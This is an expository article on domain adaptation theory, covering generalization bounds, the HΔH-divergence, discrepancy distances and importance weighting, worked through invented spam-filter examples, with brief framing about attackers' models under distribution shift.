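# Domain adaptation theory: why learned models lose accuracy when their inputs change, and what this means for attackers who must retrain

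## The guarantee behind a trained model, and the assumption it needs

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ slightly from those of other scanners, so software trained to recognise tissue in the other scanners' images would do badly on them. Domain adaptation theory is used to bound how much accuracy a model can lose after such a change, and to work out when the model can be repaired and how many new examples that takes. The theory applies equally to attackers who use learned models, for instance to guess from encrypted traffic which website someone is visiting, because their targets change too.

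The theory starts from a guarantee for the case in which nothing changes.

### One fixed rule

A spam filter, for example, takes a message as input and labels it "spam" or "legitimate". The filter's error is the probability that it mislabels a new message from a specified stream of mail. Nobody can observe this error, because it concerns messages that have not arrived yet. The developer does have a training sample of n correctly labeled messages, and can use it to compute the training error, which is the fraction of these messages that the filter mislabels.

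Suppose the developer wrote the filter's rule down before looking at any mail. Each message in the sample then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the filter's error, and the training error is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far such an average strays. As Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives it, with probability at least 1 − δ:

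error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample. With 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points.

### The price of choosing among rules

Training, however, means choosing from a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, one that does well on the sample, and the coin-toss argument doesn't hold for a rule chosen this way. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked.

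For a class of M rules, the correction is small. The chance that the sample is misleading about at least one rule is at most the sum of the chances for each rule, so ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). With a million candidate rules, the 1.2 points above increase to 2.9.

Low training error does not guarantee low expected error when the class can fit anything. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day, using a class that contains every possible table of answers. If the sample covers at most half of the students, some table will have zero training error, but its answers for the other students are only guesses, so its expected error is at least one quarter.

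Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so the count M no longer helps. But most of these rules label a finite sample in the same way as other rules in the class, so we can count the distinct labellings instead. For example, a filter that flags every message with more than t links has infinitely many possible values of t, but on ten messages with ten different link counts, those values produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

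The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and written d, turns this into a single number, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves that thresholds on a line have dimension 1, because a threshold can give one point either label but can't produce all four labellings of two points. The link filter, for example, can never flag the message with fewer links and pass the one with more. Intervals, which flag everything between a lower and an upper limit, have dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points, as *Econométrie et Machine Learning* (2017) notes, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one. Rules that add up k weighted features and flag whatever exceeds a cutoff have dimension k + 1. Some classes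 have no finite dimension. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives the example of unions of finitely many intervals, which can reproduce any labelling of any sample if one uses enough intervals.

A finite d matters because of a counting result known as Sauer's lemma. A class of dimension d produces at most n^d + 1 labellings of n points, and for large n that is a tiny share of the 2^n possible ones. Put this count where M stood, and the logarithm turns the exponent d into a factor. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the resulting bound in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in the class,

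error ≤ training error + √( (4/n) · [ d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ] )

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the gap shrinks like √(d/n). A filter with nine weighted features has d = 10. On 10,000 messages, again with δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 19 percentage points; on 40,000 messages it allows 10, and on a million 2.3. Four times the data roughly halves the gap.

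Nineteen points is a poor guarantee for such a simple filter, and the exact figure depends on the proof (Seldin's version, with larger constants, gives 29). The bound is loose because the VC dimension depends only on the class, so the bound has to hold for every distribution of mail, including ones that no mailbox would produce. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes an alternative, the Rademacher complexity, that takes the data into account. To compute it, we label each input in a sample by a fair coin toss, find the rule in the class that agrees best with those random labels, and average its fit over many sets of tosses and many samples. The result ranges from 0 for a class with a single rule to 1 for a class that can fit any labels. Replacing the VC term with twice this number usually makes the bound much tighter.

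### Where the assumption enters

The coin-toss argument assumes that the training messages come from the same distribution as future messages, and this assumption later causes the trouble. As Seldin explains, it means that the filter's loss on a training message has the same distribution as its loss on a future one. The expected training error of a fixed rule therefore equals its error on future messages. Hoeffding's inequality applies to future mail only because of this equality.

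Future mail may come from a different source than the training mail. Redko and colleagues describe a user who trains a filter on a corporate mailbox and then imports its settings on a personal computer. As n grows, the training error still converges to the filter's error on corporate mail, and Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the gap between the two. More corporate mail, or a held-out test set of it, gives a more precise estimate of that error but does not measure the error on personal mail.

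The proof for infinite classes uses the assumption a second time. It introduces a "ghost sample", a hypothetical second set of n messages from the same distribution, and substitutes the filter's error on those messages for the unobservable error. It then pools all 2n messages and splits them at random into two equal halves. For any one labelling, the probability that the halves' error rates differ by more than ε/2 is at most e^(−nε²/8). The random split is valid because any message could just as well have landed in the other half. If one half has to be corporate mail and the other private mail, that is no longer true, and the derivation of the exponential term fails.

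Without some further condition on how the two distributions relate, not even a weaker version of the bound holds. Suppose the private mailbox receives only messages that never occur in the corporate one, and the class contains a rule that is right on all corporate mail and wrong on all private mail. That rule's training error is zero for every n, and its error on private mail is 100 percent. Kouw and Loog draw the same conclusion from the proof, because the standard bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not hold across domains. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a fixed distribution among the conditions of the whole framework, which allows any distribution as long as it does not change.

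A model can lose the guarantee without losing accuracy. A filter trained on corporate mail may still work well on home users' mail, but the bound doesn't cover its accuracy there. Seldin warns that accuracy can change dramatically when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter, but offers this as an illustration, not a measurement. Finding out how far accuracy can fall requires either an experiment or a different theorem with extra terms for the distance between the two distributions.

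### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source domain is the distribution of inputs and labels that a model was trained on, and the target domain is the distribution it is used on. The model's errors on these two domains are called its source error and target error. In domain adaptation, as Kouw and Loog define it, the two domains have the same possible inputs and labels and differ only in their probabilities.

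Those probabilities can change in several ways. Suppose a corporate mailbox receives 20 percent scams, 10 percent newsletters and 70 percent ordinary correspondence. Only the scams count as spam. The filter lets through 10 percent of the scams and wrongly flags 20 percent of the newsletters and 1 percent of the correspondence, so its source error is 4.7 percent. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the mail or the labels change. All the numbers are invented.

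| Situation | Scams | Newsletters | Correspondence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain: corporate mailbox | 20% | 10% | 70% | 4.7% |
| Covariate shift: private mailbox with more newsletters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 10.4% |
| Label shift: a wave of scams | 60% | 5% | 35% | 7.4% |
| Concept shift: the user now counts newsletters as spam | 20% | 10% | 70% | 10.7% |

Under covariate shift, the frequency of each input can change, but its correct label stays the same. The private mailbox has more of the messages that the filter was always bad at, which were too rare at the office to affect its accuracy much.

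Under label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, the classes change in frequency while the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. The scams look like the old scams, and newsletters still make up one eighth of the legitimate mail. In this simplified mailbox the change would also count as covariate shift, since no message changes its label. The two shifts differ when messages are ambiguous. For example, a parcel notification whose wording is equally common among scams and legitimate mail is a scam 20 percent of the time before the wave and 60 percent afterwards, so the best guess about the same text changes from legitimate to scam.

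Under concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. The mail in the last row is identical to the mail in the first, and the filter treats it the same way, but passing a newsletter is now a mistake. The inputs alone do not reveal this change. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled examples from the target domain, whereas adapting to covariate or label shift does not require labelled data from both domains.

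Authors use these terms differently. Redko and colleagues reserve "domain adaptation" for cases where the task stays the same. If a mailbox's owner stops looking for spam and starts looking for hoaxes, they treat that as a new task. Security researchers often use "concept drift" for any of these changes, especially those that build up over time. In practice, several kinds of change tend to occur together. For example, someone's private mailbox will probably have more newsletters, a different share of scams and an owner with different ideas about what counts as junk.

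### What the user of the model has to work with

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on the data they have from the target domain. Domain adaptation proper assumes they have some. In the usual setting, as Redko and colleagues describe it, the developer has plenty of labelled source examples and some target examples with few or no labels, such as a full private inbox that nobody has sorted. In domain generalization, the developer has no target data during training and has to build a filter that will work on mailboxes nobody has seen yet.

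The direct alternative is to retrain with target labels. Someone sorts a batch of private mail by hand and trains a new filter on it. The private mailbox is then both the source and the target domain, so the standard bound holds again in full, with n counting only the newly labelled messages. This takes a lot of labelling. For the nine-feature filter, 1,000 new labels give a permitted gap of 52 percentage points, which is too large to be useful, and a million old corporate messages do not reduce it because they don't count towards n. The bound is pessimistic, and a retrained filter would very likely do better.

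### Two meanings of "complexity"

The complexity in these bounds measures how many different labellings the rules in the hypothesis class can produce, not how complicated the inputs are. The link filter has VC dimension 1 whether the messages run to ten words or ten thousand. By contrast, Redko and colleagues mention a class whose inputs are single numbers and whose rules are sine waves with one adjustable frequency, yet whose VC dimension is infinite. This example also shows that counting a model's parameters is not a reliable way to find d.

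Input complexity means how long or deep an input is, or how many steps it has. A forty-message thread is more complex than a one-line note, and a thirty-step proof is more complex than a three-step one. The standard bound has no term for complexity. If long threads are as common in training as in use, the bound covers them, but only on average over all the mail. If the filter is trained on one-line notes and then used on long threads, the frequency of the inputs has changed but their correct labels have not. This is a difficult case of covariate shift, because the target inputs hardly occur in the training data.

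## How much error a change of inputs can add

When a filter trained on corporate mail is used on private mail, the bound on its error needs an extra term for the difference between the two domains. An obvious choice is the largest change in the frequency of any set of messages. If a set makes up 10 percent of corporate mail and 40 percent of private mail, its frequency changes by 30 percentage points. As long as the correct labels stay the same, the filter's error can't rise by more than the largest such change, because the messages it mislabels are one of these sets.

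*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts with a bound of this kind and then replaces it for two reasons. First, nobody can estimate the largest change accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Second, the bound counts every difference between the domains, including those that don't affect any rule in the hypothesis class.

### The divergence and the joint error

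Their replacement counts disagreements between rules. Take two rules h and g from the class. Write S(h, g) for the probability that they label a source input differently, and T(h, g) for the same probability on a target input. The HΔH-divergence, written D here, is twice the largest gap between these probabilities that any pair of rules in the class can produce:

D = 2 · max | S(h, g) − T(h, g) |

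H is the hypothesis class, and Δ is the symmetric difference, here the set of inputs that exactly one of two rules labels 1. The factor of 2 is a convention, and the bound cancels it by dividing by 2. Computing D needs no labels, because you can check whether two rules agree on a message without knowing its true label.

The joint error λ accounts for the labels. If S(h) and T(h) are the source and target errors of a rule h, then λ is the lowest value of S(h) + T(h) among the rules in the class, and h* is the rule that achieves it. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both domains.

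The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is that, for every rule h in the class,

T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D + λ

The proof needs only the triangle inequality for classification error, which it uses twice. If h mislabels an input, then either h* mislabels it too, or h and h* disagree about it. So in any domain, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the disagreement between h and h*.

1. T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*). This is the triangle inequality in the target domain.
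2. T(h, h*) ≤ S(h, h*) + ½D. Both rules belong to the class, so their disagreement can't differ between the domains by more than ½D.
3. S(h, h*) ≤ S(h) + S(h*). This is the triangle inequality in the source domain: where h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
4. Substituting lines 2 and 3 into line 1 gives T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D + S(h*) + T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The proof does not assume that the correct labels are the same in both domains. If they change, λ absorbs the change.

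In the invented mailboxes, newsletters rise from 10 percent of the corporate mail to 40 percent of the private mail, while ordinary correspondence falls from 70 to 40 percent. Two filters that differ only in how they treat newsletters disagree on 10 percent of the corporate mail and 40 percent of the private mail. No other pair's disagreement changes more between the mailboxes, so ½D is 30 points. If the class contains a filter that makes no mistakes in either mailbox, λ is zero, and the trained filter's source error of 4.7 percent gives a bound of 34.7 percent. Its actual target error was 10.4 percent.

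When the user starts counting newsletters as spam, the mail stays the same, so D is zero. But every filter misclassifies each newsletter in one of the two domains, so λ is at least 10 points. If the best filter makes no other mistakes, the bound is 14.7 percent, while the actual error is 10.7 percent.

### The version for finite samples

In practice the developer has samples of messages and not the distributions. Suppose they have m unlabelled messages from each domain, and let D̂ be the divergence between those two samples. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in a class of VC dimension d,

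T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D̂ + 4 √( [ 2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ) ] / m ) + λ

The square-root term accounts for the risk that the samples look more alike than the domains are. It contains 2d because the relevant class now consists of disagreements between pairs of rules, and Ben-David and colleagues put the VC dimension of that class at no more than twice that of the original.

For the nine-feature filter (d = 10, δ = 0.05), this term is 57 percentage points with 10,000 messages from each domain and 6.9 with a million. Halving the divergence also halves its sampling error, so the constant 4 could be replaced by 2. With 10,000 messages, the term would then be 28 points, which is still too large to be useful. Unlabelled messages are at least easier to collect than labelled ones, since nobody has to sort them.

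The source error S(h) is also unknown. An earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), replaces it with the training error and adds the standard VC term for the labelled source sample. With a million labelled corporate messages, that term adds another 2.3 points to the filter's error bound. The 2006 bound also defines the divergence over single rules, although its proof compares the regions where two rules disagree. The 2010 version corrects this flaw.

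### Which differences count

A difference between the domains raises D only if it changes how often some pair of rules disagrees. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], which is divided into 100 strips of equal width, and target inputs come only from every second strip. These strips contain half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, so the largest change in any set's frequency is 50 percentage points.

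If the class consists of thresholds, hardly any of this matters. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and any interval covers used and unused strips in nearly equal numbers. The largest gap is 1 point, which occurs when the interval is one strip wide. For intervals, two rules can disagree on two separate pieces, and ½D is 2 points. For unions of 25 intervals, the disagreement can have 50 pieces, enough to cover every strip in use and no others, and ½D reaches the full 50 points.

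Adding rules to a class can raise D but not lower it, because D is a maximum over pairs of rules. λ is a minimum over the same rules, so adding rules can lower it but not raise it. A developer who chooses a richer class to lower λ may therefore raise D. The richer class can also have another drawback, even when D doesn't change.

### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. In both domains, the correct label is 1 between 0.5 and 1.2 and 0 elsewhere. This is covariate shift, and half of the target inputs lie outside the source range.

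Suppose first that the class consists of thresholds that label everything above a cut as 1. The cut at 0.5 is the only one with source error 0. In the target domain it labels everything 1, which is wrong between 1.2 and 1.5, so its target error is 0.3.

Thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so the divergence term ½D is 0.5. The threshold at 0.5 has the lowest joint error, 0 + 0.3, so λ is 0.3. No label has changed, but λ is above zero because no single threshold can switch the prediction back to 0 at 1.2. The bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, while the true target error is 0.3.

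The learned rule and h* are the same rule here, so they never disagree, and lines 1 and 3 of the proof hold with equality. The extra 0.5 therefore comes entirely from line 2, which replaces an actual difference of zero with the largest difference over all pairs of thresholds.

Now let the class consist of intervals. The interval from 0.5 to 1.2 is right everywhere, so λ falls to 0 and the bound to 0.5. But the source data, however plentiful, no longer determine which interval to pick, because every interval that starts at 0.5 and ends at 1.0 or later has source error 0. A method that picks the shortest such interval stops at 1.0 and has a target error of 0.2. A method that picks a long one, ending past 1.5, has a target error of 0.3, the same as the threshold.

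Unions of two intervals allow even more target error. One such union labels inputs from 0.5 to 1.0 and from 1.2 to 1.5 as 1. It is right on every source input and wrong on every target input above 1.0, so its target error is 0.5, the most the bound allows.

| Hypothesis class | ½D | λ | Bound at source error 0 | Actual target error of rules with source error 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
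| Intervals | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Unions of two intervals | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

So the bound can be very loose for the rule that a developer has, even though for some classes nobody could lower it without further assumptions, because some rule in the class reaches it. A low λ means that a good rule exists, but whether the learning method will find it depends on preferences built into the method, such as a preference for short intervals.

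### The bound allows a loss but cannot prove one

The filter's target error was 10.4 percent in a mailbox with many newsletters. If the filter moves instead to a mailbox with only ordinary correspondence, the scams and newsletters that made up 30 percent of the corporate mail disappear. ½D is again 30 points and λ is again zero, so the bound is again 34.7 percent. But the filter's error falls from 4.7 percent to 1 percent, because it mislabels only 1 percent of correspondence. The divergence measures how much the mail has changed, not whether it has become harder or easier to classify.

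The proof also works with the two domains swapped, which gives a lower limit:

T(h) ≥ S(h) − ½D − λ

This limit is never above the source error, so the theorem cannot show that a model has lost accuracy, however large D and λ are. Showing a loss requires a measurement, or a different kind of proof that constructs domains on which adaptation must fail.

A large divergence does not by itself show that a model has stopped working. If a defender changes their traffic so that it diverges widely from the attacker's training data, the attacker loses the guarantee on their model's accuracy, but the accuracy might still be as high as before.

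### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Computing D directly would mean searching through all pairs of rules. Ben-David and colleagues use a shortcut. They label every source input 0 and every target input 1, whatever its real label, and train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If it assigns a share e of the inputs to the wrong domain, with equally many inputs from each, then

proxy A-distance = 2 · (1 − 2e)

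A classifier that does no better than a coin toss has e = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and one that makes no errors gives the maximum distance of 2. In the example with inputs on [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], any threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 separates the domains as well as a threshold can. It misclassifies a quarter of the inputs, so the distance is 1. Half of that is 0.5, the same value as before.

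In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues applied this to 500,000 words of financial news and 500,000 words of biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, a linear classifier assigned only about 5 percent of the words to the wrong domain, which gives a distance of 1.796.

The estimate is called a "proxy" because it is usually too low. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable, so developers train one that minimises a smoother loss, and it may miss differences that the best one would find. The method also uses single rules, whereas D is defined over pairs of rules. Both shortcuts lower the estimate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that it is a lower bound, while the theorem's guarantee requires an upper bound. A classifier that separates fresh inputs from the two domains well therefore shows that the domains differ, but if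 it fails, a better classifier might still succeed.

The joint error, λ, is harder to estimate because that requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. For product reviews they assume that λ is negligible, because one classifier that covers all the positive and negative words should work for both books and kitchenware. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about reviews and doesn't follow from the data.

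The source data don't reveal a large λ either. In ordinary learning, high training error shows that a class is too simple for the task. In domain adaptation, Ben-David and colleagues note, a labelling function can agree with some rule in the class on the whole source domain and still be far from every rule on the target. In the threshold example, the fit to the source is perfect, yet λ is 0.3. Ben-David and colleagues believe such cases do not occur in realistic problems if the class is rich enough. They offer no proof, and a richer class brings back the problem of undetermined rules.

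Most later bounds also contain a term that cannot be estimated. Redko and colleagues compiled a table of 24 learning bounds, and 16 of them have such a term.

### Discrepancy distances

The HΔH-divergence applies only when predictions are scored as right or wrong. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend it to other measures of error, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. Their discrepancy distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between the average loss of one rule measured against the other in the first domain and the same average in the second. When the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, this distance equals ½D. They also use Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension when estimating the distance, so the sampling term depends on the data and is often smaller.

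They also change the rest of the bound. Let h_S be the rule in the class with the lowest source error and h_T the rule with the lowest target error. Then

T(h) ≤ T(h_T) + S(h, h_S) + discrepancy + S(h_S, h_T)

The new bound compares h with the best rule in the class for the target domain. It improves most on the bound of Ben-David and colleagues when every rule in the class fits the task badly. Suppose the class contains a single rule, with an error of 20 percent in both domains. The new bound is then 20 percent plus the discrepancy. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 60 percent plus the discrepancy, because it includes the 20 percent error three times, once as the source error and twice in λ.

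Neither bound is always better, as Mansour and colleagues acknowledge. In the threshold example, the older bound is better if we also allow thresholds that label everything below a cut as 1. The best target rule is then "1 below 1.2", which makes no mistakes in the target domain, while the best source rule is still "1 above 0.5". The two rules disagree on half of the source inputs, so the new bound for the learned rule is 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is no guarantee. The older bound is still 0.8, because one compromise rule does tolerably well in both domains.

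Mansour and colleagues also ask how far a model trained on the source would differ from the model that the same method would have produced from target data. For methods such as support vector machines, which penalise complicated rules, they bound the difference in loss on every single input by

κσ · √( discrepancy / r )

Here r is the strength of the penalty, κ bounds the size of the inputs in the space where the method works, and σ bounds how quickly the loss changes with the prediction. The result requires that the target's labelling function belongs to the class and that the source sample has the same labels in both domains. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to a change of domain, but if the penalty is too strong, the model will fit neither domain well.

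### Looking at fewer pairs of rules

All the slack in the threshold example came from taking the worst case over every pair of rules, so several authors have tried to restrict the pairs.

*Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) holds one rule fixed, the model that the developer has. It then compares how often each other rule disagrees with that model in the source domain and in the target domain. The largest increase from source to target is called the disparity discrepancy. It can replace ½D in the bound because line 2 of the proof only compares h with h*.

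Suppose that source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the model is a cut at 0.5. In the target domain, the inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 move below 0.1, and those between 0.8 and 0.9 move above 0.9. A cut at 0.1 and a cut at 0.9 disagree on 80 percent of the source inputs and 60 percent of the target inputs, so ½D is 20 points. If one of the two rules has to be the cut at 0.5, the largest gap between the source and target disagreement rates falls to 10 points, even with thresholds in both directions. That is still too high, because the model gives the inputs that moved the same labels as before. In the example with inputs on [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], requiring one rule to be the learned cut doesn't reduce the gap. A cut at 1.5 disagrees with the learned cut on every target input and half of the source inputs, so the gap is still 50 points.

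The main benefit is that training software can search for one rule more easily than for two. Zhang and colleagues use this to build a method that looks for features on which the discrepancy is small. They also extend the theory to models that choose among k classes by giving each a score. Their margin version counts a correct answer as a partial mistake if its score does not exceed the best alternative's by an amount set by a parameter ρ. A larger ρ shrinks the terms for sampling error, but it makes a low loss on the source data harder to achieve. One of those terms is the Rademacher complexity multiplied by 2k²/ρ. For a model that picks among 100 websites, that factor is 20,000/ρ, so the bound is more useful for designing training methods than for predicting an error rate.

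Another way to avoid the worst case is to average over rules. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where a developer has a weighting over many rules instead of a single rule. It takes the average disagreement between two rules drawn from that weighting, and defines distance as the gap between this average on source inputs and on target inputs. The paper proves that this distance is never larger than the HΔH-divergence, and it can be far smaller. In the threshold example, suppose the weighting is even over all cuts between 0.45 and 0.55. Two random cuts disagree on average on 3.3 percent of source inputs and 1.7 percent of target inputs, so the gap is 1.7 points, compared with 50 in the worst case. The guarantee then covers the average error of the weighted rules, and the bound still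 contains a term that requires target labels.

Considering only rules close to the good ones would give a tighter bound. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) argues that algorithms can't use such bounds, because the local discrepancies they depend on can't be estimated in standard domain adaptation. The bounds may still explain why adaptation works in a given case, but they don't help a developer decide whether to trust a model.

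### Bounds from 2026

The basic form of the bound has changed little since 2010. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) applies it to models that reach an answer through intermediate steps. The training inputs are the source domain, and the inputs that arise along an oracle's sequence of steps are the target domain. The error on those steps is then at most the sum of the training error, a discrepancy term, and Rademacher terms for the sampling error.

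All of these bounds compare one source with one target. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies domain generalization with several source domains, for instance n labelled messages from each of m mailboxes. It assumes that all the mailboxes, including the unseen one, are drawn at random from one pool. The mailboxes are then a sample too, so the standard theory applies both to the messages within each mailbox and to the mailboxes themselves.

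This adds two terms to the usual ones. The first is a Rademacher complexity over domains, which measures how well the rules' error rates on whole mailboxes can match random signs. The second accounts for chance in which mailboxes were sampled. It shrinks like 1/√m, so four times as many mailboxes halve it, but more messages from the same mailboxes leave it unchanged. An earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues (2024), which Wang and colleagues set out to improve, has only one term for chance. That term depends on the product of m and n, so doubling the number of messages per mailbox reduces it as much as doubling the number of mailboxes.

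The new term for luck also depends on the features that the model computes from its inputs. It is smaller if the domains look alike in those features and if the space of features has higher curvature. Wang and colleagues tested the effects of curvature and of the number of source domains on three collections of images, each time measuring the error on a target domain left out of training. More source domains and higher curvature each usually reduced the gap between training error and target error. But when photographs were the target in one collection, the gap was small at every curvature and fluctuated randomly with the number of source domains, and when clip art was the target in another, the number of domains made little difference. These experiments support the direction of the predictions but do not test the size of the bound.

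The theorem assumes a random draw, so it covers a new mailbox only if that mailbox comes from the same pool as the old ones. It gives no guarantee against an opponent who deliberately picks a new domain where the model does badly.

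## When a model can be corrected without new labels, and when it cannot

The bounds above cover a model trained only on source data, and they use the target inputs only to measure how different the domains are. A developer with many unlabeled private messages can also use them to change the model. The developer can give more weight to the corporate messages that resemble private mail, or train the filter on features in which the two mailboxes look alike. Each method works under some conditions, but the developer usually can't tell from the data when those conditions fail.

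### Reweighting the source examples

The importance weight of an input is its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. In the invented mailboxes, newsletters rise from 10 to 40 percent of the mail, so each newsletter has a weight of 4 if the mix of newsletters stays the same. Scams have a weight of 1, and ordinary correspondence, which falls from 70 to 40 percent, has a weight of 0.57.

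To estimate the target error from source data, we multiply each mistake by the weight of its message and then average. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the target domain, Q(x) for its probability in the source domain, and loss(x) for the chance that the filter mislabels it. The expected result is

Σ Q(x) · [ P(x) / Q(x) ] · loss(x) = Σ P(x) · loss(x)

Q(x) cancels, and the right-hand side is the target error. For the spam filter, the scams contribute 0.2 × 1 × 10 percent, the newsletters 0.1 × 4 × 20 percent and the correspondence 0.7 × 0.57 × 1 percent. The sum, 10.4 percent, is the filter's true error on private mail, even though all the labels come from corporate mail.

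The cancellation works only if loss(x) is the same in both domains, so it requires covariate shift. When the user starts counting newsletters as spam, the mail doesn't change, so every weight is 1 and the weighted error stays at 4.7 percent, while the true error is 10.7 percent.

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled messages. Estimating P and Q separately and dividing one by the other works badly when the inputs have many features. The developer can instead train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If its training data contain equally many messages from each mailbox, and it gives a newsletter a 0.8 probability of coming from the private one, the newsletter's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

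Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. In the wave of scams, spam rises from 20 to 60 percent of the mail, so each spam message gets a weight of 3 and each legitimate message a weight of 0.5. The developer can work out the new share of spam without labeling any of the new mail. On corporate mail, the filter flags 90 percent of the spam and 3.4 percent of the legitimate messages. If it flags 55.4 percent of the new mail, then spam must make up about 60 percent of it, because no other share would produce that rate. This assumes that the new spam looks like the old spam.

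### What uneven weights cost

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but it can still be far off for any one sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far. Let M be the largest weight and W the mean squared weight in the source domain. For a single fixed rule and n source examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted training error + 2M · ln(1/δ) / 3n + √( 2W · ln(1/δ) / n )

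For large n the square-root term dominates, and it depends on n only through the ratio n/W. So n labelled source examples are roughly as useful as n/W labelled target examples. The weights always average 1, so W equals 1 plus their variance. If all the weights are equal, W is 1 and source examples are as useful as the same number of target examples.

For the move to the private mailbox, W is 2.03, so 10,000 corporate messages are worth about 4,900 private ones. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all the weights were 1. A developer could instead discard corporate messages at random until the remaining ones match the private mail, but this keeps only one message in M, here 2,500 of the 10,000.

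The loss of precision isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough, and the class contains a rule that is always wrong, then with at least a small fixed probability the weighted training error of some rule in the class is off by √((W − 1)/4n) or more.

W can grow quickly as the domains move apart. Suppose each input is a single number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both domains, with mean 0 in the source and 2 in the target. The weight of input x is then e^(2x − 2), and W, the mean squared weight, is e⁴, or about 55. A sample of 10,000 source examples is therefore worth about 180 target examples. In general, if the means differ by a, W is e^(a²).

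| Difference between the means | Mean squared weight | Worth of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 |

So much is lost because few source examples lie where target inputs are common. With a source mean of 0 and a target mean of 2, half of the target inputs are above 2, but only 2.3 percent of the source inputs are. About 16 percent of the target inputs are above 3, but only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 source examples are, and each of those has a weight of 55 or more. If one of them happens to be mislabelled, the estimate changes substantially.

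Small changes in many features have the same effect, because the values of W multiply when the features are independent. If the means of sixteen such features each move by half a standard deviation, the combined W is also e⁴.

The figure of 180 is a rule of thumb based on the variance of the estimate. The bound above doesn't apply to bell curves, because their weights have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues prove a different bound for that case, which needs only a finite W. Its gap shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of 4.

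If the target is spread more widely than the source, even W can be infinite. For bell curves, this happens when the source's standard deviation is about 71 percent of the target's or less. Cortes and colleagues give the example of two curves with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 in the source and 10 in the target. Although the source covers the centre of the target, a sample of n source examples contains a few extreme ones whose weights are of the order of n^0.99, and these almost entirely determine which rule the method picks.

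They also ran an experiment with points on a plane, labeled positive inside a circle and negative elsewhere. When the source's spread was 0.3 times the target's, the error after reweighting stayed close to 50 percent even with 5,000 training points. When it was 0.75 times the target's, just above the 71 percent limit, the error fell fairly quickly as training points were added.

Developers often cap large weights. In the experiment with a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1 percent of the weights, and then it increased the error. Cortes and colleagues got better results by sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average. This makes the estimate slightly biased but less variable, and the error fell faster than with the exact weights.

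Importance weights may have little effect on deep networks. If a model labels every training example correctly, its weighted training error is zero whatever the weights are, so the weights can't be used to choose between such models. Large networks often fit their training data this well. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that importance weights changed deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored part of the effect.

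### Target inputs that never occur in the source

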